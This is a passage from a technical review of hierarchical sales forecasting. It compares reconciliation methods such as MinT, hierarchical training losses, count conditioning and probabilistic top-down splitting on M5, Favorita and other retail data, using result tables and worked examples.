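| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.403 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.494 | 0.466 | 0.693 | 0.469 |
| Analgesics | 0.702 | 0.933 | 0.836 | 0.687 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.551 |
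| Cheese | 0.532 | 1.215 | 0.742 | 0.477 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.549 | 0.332 |
| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.907 | 0.617 | 0.650 |
| Snack crackers | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.790 |

Reconciling LightGBM with the simpler forecasts made it worse on eight of the nine data sets, including by 17% on the M5. The same step made the world model worse on all nine. Poor upper-level forecasts are an obvious cause, because they ignored the price and promotion plans that the product models used. When a store runs a large promotion, the product forecasts rise but the store forecast does not, so reconciliation removes part of a correct increase.

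Bad weights must also have played a part. For cheese, the combined forecast scored 1.215, worse than LightGBM alone (0.532) and the best reconciled exponential smoothing (0.742). Weights that reflected the true reliability of unbiased forecasts would not, on average, make the combined forecast worse than LightGBM alone. Iyer and Dabbeeru do not investigate the cause, but past errors may have been a poor guide to each model's accuracy in the test periods.

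Averaging LightGBM with the world model, a different product model, worked better. With equal weights and no upper-level forecasts, the average reduced the M5 score by 5.6% compared with LightGBM alone. It also reduced an error of the kind that reconciliation is supposed to catch. When Iyer and Dabbeeru scored sales summed over each 28-day period, LightGBM's error on the M5 was 0.953, against 0.589 for the average, which suggests that LightGBM's daily errors often persisted in the same direction.

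On data that Iyer and Dabbeeru held out of the tuning, the average was the most accurate of the three forecasts on only three of eight data sets, but it was never the least accurate. They also tested the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that learned from the retailers' data, and three foundation models, which learn from large collections of other series and can forecast a retailer's sales without further training. On the M5, these untuned models scored between 0.964 and 1.184, and none came close to the tuned pair.

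Iyer and Dabbeeru acknowledge that they did not test whether reconciling a tuned model's product forecasts with equally well tuned forecasts for every other level works better than adding up the product forecasts. They left this out because it requires running the tuned models at all levels. Their result is a reason not to combine a strong product model with weak upper-level forecasts, but it does not contradict the success Ma and Fildes had with LightGBM at both levels.

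### Finding good forecasts for the upper levels

Ma and Fildes report that N-BEATS, the neural network Anderer used to forecast total sales, scored 0.344 for the total in the official period and 0.585 in the period before it (lower is better). Their direct LightGBM model scored better in both periods, at 0.188 and 0.565, when its product forecasts were added up. Anderer's finished entry scored 0.186 for total sales, far better than the N-BEATS forecast it was aligned with, probably because Anderer used N-BEATS only to set the overall level for the 28 days, while LightGBM determined how sales varied from day to day. MinT uses a separate upper-level forecast for each day, so N-BEATS's daily errors would have affected the reconciled forecasts by an amount that depended on the weights.

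An approach that takes less work is to use the product model itself for the upper levels, by giving it the past sales of a store or the whole chain. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, show that this can fail badly. A decision tree forecasts by averaging values from its training data, so it cannot predict more than the largest value in that data. A boosted model such as LightGBM adds up many trees and is not strictly bound by this limit, but none of the 48 models they fitted to simulated data forecast a total above the largest training value.

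If the total is g times as large as the biggest value in the training data, and the forecast cannot exceed that value, the percentage error is at least

1 − 1/g

When Islam and Mohammed converted the M5 data to monthly sales, the total was 113 times the largest single series, which implies an error of at least 99.1%. The model forecast about 1/496 of actual sales, a measured error of 99.8%. Errors were already large well below the top of the hierarchy, at 62% for departments in each store and 97% for whole stores.

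OLS can badly distort correct product forecasts when the same model's forecast for the total is far too low. Suppose a chain has 99 products, and the model correctly forecasts 10 units for each but forecasts only 10 units for the total instead of 990. OLS would raise the total to 19.8 and lower every product to 0.2. Variance scaling would do much less harm if the model had made similar errors on past totals, because it would then give the total's forecast very little weight.

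None of the M5 winners had this problem, because they added up their product forecasts. Researchers who reconcile forecasts normally avoid it too, by fitting a model to each aggregate's own history. Islam and Mohammed encountered it at their employer, an online marketplace for field services that wanted one model for every level. They also reproduced it on three public data sets.

Including every level in the training data reduced the M5 error for the total only from 99.7% to 69.1%, because a single series for the total has almost no influence among 30,490 product series. A similar problem may explain why the LightGBM forecast of total sales in *The Nixtlaverse* was so poor before reconciliation. Its software fits one shared model to all the series it receives, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

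Islam and Mohammed found three remedies that work much better. The table gives the average percentage error for total M5 sales over 12 months, first when the model forecasts each month from actual sales up to the previous month, then when it must use its own earlier forecasts instead.

| Remedy | Actual past sales | Its own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Divide each series by its average | 8.2% | 17.9% |
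| Forecast the change from the same month a year earlier | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Add the total to the training data with a large weight | 14.7% | 33.6% |

Earlier researchers had already recommended dividing by the average for global models. Islam and Mohammed add a measurement of what happens without this step. They also cite Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024), who found that a shared LightGBM model was accurate at every level of 3,049 small M5 hierarchies, each covering one product in ten stores. In those hierarchies, the totals were only about ten times as large as the individual series, and the training data included the totals.

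A model that avoids this failure may still forecast totals too poorly to be worth reconciling. Islam and Mohammed report that their corrected models were only about as accurate for totals as repeating the sales of a year earlier. By contrast, the middle-out model of Ma and Fildes, which learned directly from the 70 department series, had an average error for total sales of 0.315 over the five periods, compared with 0.420 and 0.459 for the two bottom-up LightGBM models. On this evidence, a retailer that wants to reconcile strong product forecasts should train a separate model on the aggregates, with the same care and the same information about prices and events as the product model.

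## Other retail hierarchies and methods built for their size

As far as their papers show, the M5 tests by Ma and Fildes, by Nixtla and by Iyer and Dabbeeru all ignored the correlations between forecast errors. Other researchers have accounted for these correlations, mostly in much smaller retail hierarchies. Several groups have also looked for ways to make forecasts add up without a large covariance matrix, or without adjusting the bottom level.

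### MinT in one supermarket and ten Walmart stores

Oliveira and Ramos (2019), in *Assessing the Performance of Hierarchical Forecasting Methods on the Retail Sector*, tested MinT with shrinkage on weekly sales from a large store of Pingo Doce, a Portuguese supermarket chain. The hierarchy has 1,751 series, about a twenty-fourth as many as the M5. They fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing models to each series, starting with 139 weeks of data, and forecast up to 12 weeks ahead from 23 successive dates. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error from the base forecasts to the MinT forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

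| Level | Number of series | ARIMA, 1 week | ARIMA, 1–12 weeks | Exponential smoothing, 1 week | Exponential smoothing, 1–12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 1 | −26.3 | −14.4 | −8.5 | −0.1 |
| Area | 6 | −26.7 | −17.0 | −9.4 | −5.3 |
| Division | 21 | −20.5 | −14.9 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Family | 73 | −10.2 | −11.0 | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Category | 203 | −6.0 | −6.7 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Subcategory | 459 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
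| Product | 988 | +1.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| All series | 1,751 | −1.7 | −3.4 | −0.6 | +1.1 |

With ARIMA, the gains were large for the store and its main areas but close to zero for individual products. With exponential smoothing, MinT made the product forecasts slightly worse at every horizon. Even before reconciliation, the ARIMA forecast of the store's total had a squared error 38% to 45% lower than the exponential smoothing forecast, so the ARIMA gains did not come from correcting a poor forecast of the total.

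MinT compared well with the alternatives. Bottom-up more than doubled the squared error of the ARIMA forecast for the store, and OLS, which ignores the size of a series, roughly doubled it for products. Variance scaling reduced the store's error by 25% over 12 weeks, compared with 14% for MinT, but it did worse than MinT for products, where it increased the error by 1.2%.

These data were easier to forecast than the M5 data in one important respect, because Oliveira and Ramos kept only products that sold every week. Their series therefore have none of the zeros that make daily store sales hard to forecast. Their models were local and ignored promotions, although the chain had moved to continuous promotions in 2012. A good global model might have made bottom-up forecasts much more competitive.

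Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026) used Walmart sales in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, but their hierarchy has only 14 series: the total, three states and ten stores. The M5 has about 3,000 times as many. Their lowest-level series each cover a whole store, so the test provides no evidence about products. They made base forecasts with Prophet, Meta's forecasting program, using 261 weeks of data to forecast the next 21.

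Their method accounts for uncertainty in W, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. They resample the past errors 5,000 times to get a plausible range for each entry of the inverse of W. They then choose the reconciliation weights that give the smallest past errors under the least favourable values in those ranges. The table shows percentage changes in root mean squared error compared with the base forecasts, averaged over the series at each level.

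| Method | Total | States | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +12.9 | +11.8 | 0.0 |
| OLS | +1.1 | −0.2 | −11.5 |
| MinT | −3.3 | −4.5 | −12.8 |
| Robust method | −18.3 | −19.3 | −24.9 |

MinT improved all three levels, and the robust method improved them much more. Some of the robust method's advantage may come from dropping the condition SPS = S rather than from its treatment of W. Without that condition, it can, for example, scale all the forecasts up or down if past forecasts were too low or too high. On Australian tourism data, MinT was better than the robust method at both levels below the national total. Aikawa and colleagues consider their method impractical for very large hierarchies, because the optimisation problem grows with the number of series and the length of the history.

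### Putting the hierarchy into the training loss

A retailer can also keep bottom-up forecasting and change what the product model learns. Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, trained LightGBM with a loss function that includes the errors of every total to which a product belongs:

L = ½ Σ eᵢ² / (K nᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the forecast error for series i, nᵢ is the number of bottom-level series it contains, and K is the number of levels. The divisor keeps errors in the large totals from outweighing errors in the products.

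In the coffee example there are two levels, so the divisor is 4 for the chain and 2 for each store. If the forecasts for both stores are 5 units too low, the chain's forecast is 10 too low and the loss is ½(100/4 + 25/2 + 25/2) = 25. If A's forecast is 5 too low and B's is 5 too high, the errors cancel for the chain and the loss is 12.5. Ordinary squared error is the same in both cases. The hierarchical loss therefore adds a penalty for shared errors, which, according to Ma and Fildes, made the totals in bottom-up forecasts unstable.

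LightGBM learns from the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each forecast moved slightly. With this loss and two stores, the gradient for a store is the average of its own error and the mean error of both. If store A's forecast is 5 units too low and store B's is 7 too low, the corrections are 5.5 and 6.5 instead of 5 and 7. The program calculates the gradient by adding up the product errors, scaling them and passing them back down using the sparse summing matrix. This calculation needs neither W nor a matrix inverse, and the finished forecasts add up because the model forecasts only products.

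Sprangers and colleagues tested this on 28 days of M5 sales and averaged the results over ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained a separate LightGBM model for each of the twelve levels and reconciled the forecasts using methods including full MinT with shrinkage. The table shows errors relative to bottom-up forecasting with ordinary squared-error training, which is set to 1.00. Lower is better.

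| Method | Root mean squared error, all series | Mean absolute error, all series | Mean absolute error, total sales | Mean absolute error, products in each store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, hierarchical loss | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Bottom-up, Tweedie loss | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Separate models, unreconciled | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| Separate models, WLS with variance scaling | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
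| Separate models, MinT | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

(The Tweedie row is for the version that used the hierarchical loss to decide when to stop training.)

The hierarchical loss clearly beat MinT on squared error, which the large totals dominate. On absolute error the two performed almost equally, and MinT was slightly better for products in each store. MinT reduced the squared error of the separate models by about 15%, but their direct forecast of total sales was so poor that the reconciled forecasts still lost to plain bottom-up. Weak upper-level forecasts therefore undermine this comparison, as they did Iyer and Dabbeeru's.

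The hierarchical loss improved on ordinary squared error by 1% to 2% in the first two weeks and by about 20% in the last two. The gap may have widened because the model was recursive, so shared errors could build up from day to day. Replacing the real groupings with random ones made the forecasts 5% worse than those from ordinary squared error, so the gain depended on the actual hierarchy. Adding weekly, monthly and yearly totals to the hierarchical loss raised the squared-error measure from 0.87 to 1.33.

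The second test used data from bol, a European online retailer with about 5 million products on sale at any time. The company's existing system trained LightGBM with a Tweedie loss. Sprangers and colleagues replaced that loss with the hierarchical loss, using four levels: products, about 6,000 seasonality groups, about 70 product groups and the total. On past sales from July 2021 to January 2022, the new loss reduced the root mean squared error for products by 1% to 2% and the mean absolute error by about 10%. For the groups, the reductions were around 5% to 10%.

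Ordinary squared error also beat the Tweedie loss in most comparisons, so part of that gain came from dropping the Tweedie loss rather than from the hierarchy. The Tweedie loss was still better, often by up to 5%, for products that sold more than 100 units a week. There was no comparison with MinT at bol.

### Reconciling counts with many zeros

The forecasts so far have been single numbers, but a shop that wants to avoid running out of stock also needs to know how likely high demand is. The simplest way to reconcile whole distributions is to assume that they are Gaussian, or bell-shaped. MinT's formula for the mean doesn't require this assumption, but probability forecasts that assume a Gaussian distribution can be badly wrong for slow-selling products.

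A product that sells one unit on 40% of days and none on the others has mean daily sales of 0.4 units and a standard deviation of 0.49. A Gaussian forecast with those values gives a 21% chance of negative sales and puts half of the probability between 0.07 and 0.73 units, where no outcome is possible. Reconciliation then shifts the whole curve up or down, when it should instead change the probability of a sale.

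Conditioning avoids this by working with possible outcomes instead of curves. It multiplies the probability of each combination of bottom-level sales by the probability that the direct forecast assigns to the corresponding total. Suppose two stores each have an independent 40% chance of selling one unit, and a direct forecast of their combined sales assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to totals of 0, 1 and 2.

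| Total sales | From the store forecasts | Direct forecast | Product of the two | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.13 |

Dividing the products by their sum, 0.36, gives the last column. The chance of a sale in each store rises from 40% to about 47%. The expected total is 0.93, between the 0.8 implied by the store forecasts and the 1.1 from the direct forecast. In every possible outcome, the store sales are still whole numbers that add up to the total.

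*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) reports that conditioning greatly improved on Gaussian reconciliation, but in hierarchies that sum one series over time rather than across products. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) tested a different method for counts on M5 products, with each product's stores at the bottom of the hierarchy and states at the top. The test covered only products that never sold more than four units a day in any store. The method improved on the base forecasts and beat the other reconciliation methods tested, but was only competitive with an empirical benchmark.

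Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) compare conditioning directly with MinT in *fable.intermittent*. They forecast daily sales of 118 pasta products, four brands and the total, 123 series in all. For conditioning, they used exponential smoothing with a Tweedie distribution for the products and ordinary exponential smoothing for the aggregates. The hierarchy is mixed, with counts at the bottom and smooth series above. For MinT, they used ordinary exponential smoothing throughout.

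They scored the mean forecasts by RMSSE and the distributions by quantile loss. A 75% quantile is a level that sales should stay at or below three quarters of the time. Its loss is 0.75 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each unit it is too high, scaled here for each series.

| Forecasts | RMSSE | Loss at the 75% quantile | Loss at the 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing throughout | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.060 |
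| The same, reconciled with MinT | 0.799 | 0.572 | 0.058 |
| Mixed forecasts | 0.741 | 0.433 | 0.052 |
| The same, reconciled with BUIS | 0.733 | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| The same, reconciled with MixCond | 0.735 | 0.420 | 0.060 |
| The same, reconciled with TDcond | 0.796 | 0.442 | 0.058 |

BUIS and MixCond, two conditioning methods, clearly beat MinT on the first two measures. But most of that lead existed before reconciliation, because they started from the mixed forecasts, which were better than MinT's base forecasts. BUIS reduced the RMSSE of its base forecasts by 1.1%, and MinT reduced that of its own by 0.5%. Damato and colleagues did not apply MinT to the mixed forecasts, which would have separated the effect of the reconciliation method from that of the base forecasts. At the 99.5% quantile, which matters for safety stock, all three conditioning methods made the mixed forecasts worse.

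Conditioning also becomes unreliable in large hierarchies if the forecaster treats product sales as independent. Suppose 400 products each sell one unit a day on average, with a variance of one. Under independence, their total has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. A direct forecast of 500 for the total is five standard deviations above that mean, so almost no simulated combinations of product sales come near it. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026) report in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* that existing software for mixed hierarchies failed with numerical errors on both the full M5 and Favorita.

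### Forecasting a few totals and splitting them

Zambon and colleagues developed e2eTD, a method for hierarchies of this size that makes no direct forecasts for products. For the M5, they forecast only the 154 series at levels 1 to 9, using exponential smoothing that accounts for holidays and food benefit days. They reconciled those forecasts under the Gaussian assumption, which is reasonable for large, smooth series, and simulated many possible sales figures for each department in each store. They then split each simulated figure among the products at random, with probabilities based on past sales.

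If a product's past daily sales are independent and Poisson-distributed, averaging 0.5 units in store A and 1 in store B, a simulated total of 2 gives A no units with probability 4/9, one with probability 4/9, and two with probability 1/9, and B gets the rest. On average A gets a third of the total, as in ordinary top-down forecasting, but the individual simulations preserve the zeros and occasional larger sales. For a department with 416 products, the method splits the total between two groups of 208, then keeps splitting each group until it reaches single products.

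For each split, the method estimates how the two groups' sales have moved together, giving recent days more weight, so it doesn't require sales to be independent. Each simulation gives sales for every product, so adding them up within each simulation produces coherent distributions at all levels.

The table compares methods by weighted scaled pinball loss, which averages the quantile loss over nine quantiles. Lower values are better. The Favorita dataset used here has about 300,000 series in total, and e2eTD forecasts 848 of them directly. The bottom level has 161,480 series.

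| Method | M5, average of levels | M5, total sales | M5, products in each store | Favorita, average of levels | Favorita, products in each store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2eTD | 0.164 | 0.074 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Top-down with independent products | 0.215 | 0.122 | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| HINT, a neural network | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.504 |
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.436 | 0.509 | 0.310 | 0.196 | 0.244 |
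| WLS on seasonal naive forecasts | 0.300 | 0.241 | 0.410 | 0.251 | 0.375 |

The e2eTD score would have placed 11th of 892 teams in the M5 uncertainty contest, although its designers had the advantage of working after the results were public. On a laptop, the method took about 4 minutes for the M5 and 17 for Favorita. By contrast, *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024), which applies a Bayesian method to all the M5 series, describes making base forecasts for every series as extremely time-consuming.

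Zambon and colleagues did not include MinT in their comparison. They limited it to methods that run on a laptop and called full MinT computationally infeasible for these data, although Sprangers and colleagues had run it on the M5. They instead applied WLS to forecasts that repeat the sales from a week earlier. Those forecasts are so weak that little can be learned about reconciliation from the poor scores of WLS.

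Removing the reconciliation of upper-level forecasts from e2eTD raised the average loss by 8.8% on the M5 and 7.3% on Favorita. For products in each store, the loss rose by only 0.6% and 0.3%. Reconciliation helped even in a method designed to avoid most of it, again mainly at the upper levels. It is also much easier at those levels, because a covariance matrix for 154 series has only 11,935 distinct entries.

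Splitting by past sales has the usual weakness of top-down forecasting. The method uses promotions only to forecast the aggregates, so it can't predict that a price cut will move customers from one brand of coffee to another. The good results for products suggest that this mattered little in the two test months, but they don't show how the method would perform when prices or the product range change quickly.

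### Favouring chosen levels

A retailer may care more about some levels than others, perhaps because store totals determine staffing. These priorities make no difference to MinT's forecasts if its assumptions hold. The priorities can matter when the models are wrong, and the method in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* lets the forecaster set them.

The method estimates all the forecasting models together. Related series share information about their smoothing settings, so the settings for a series with little history are based partly on data from the others. The forecaster also gives chosen series a weight, λ. With λ = 2, each past observation of those series counts twice, so their data have more influence on the shared settings. A penalty reduces the gaps between the levels but doesn't remove them, so the forecasts are only approximately coherent.

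The tests included MinT and used simulated data and Australian tourism data, not retail sales. On the tourism data, giving extra weight to the national total produced a root mean squared error of 1,764 for that series, compared with 1,782 for MinT. Giving extra weight to the four purposes of travel reduced their error to 675, compared with 683 for the better of two MinT versions. Both improvements are about 1%. MinT's 95% intervals for the national total were also too narrow, containing 80% or 88% of outcomes depending on the base forecasts, compared with 90% for the version that favoured the total.

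In the simulations, MinT scored better overall on whole distributions, at 13.7 against 13.8 to 14.0 for the penalised versions. Favouring the top level gave the largest top-level error of all eight methods, 12.94 compared with 12.50 for separate, unreconciled models. (The paper's table contradicts its text, which describes this as an improvement over the other penalised versions.) The model fitted the top level badly, so giving that level more weight spread the poor fit instead of correcting it.

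Fitting the models to a hierarchy of fewer than 500 series took up to four hours for each forecasting date on a high-performance computing system. A retailer would also have to remove the remaining gaps between the forecast for a total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts. In the tourism test that favoured the national total, the national forecast differed from the sum of the regional forecasts by 235 units on average, compared with 321 when the models were fitted separately.
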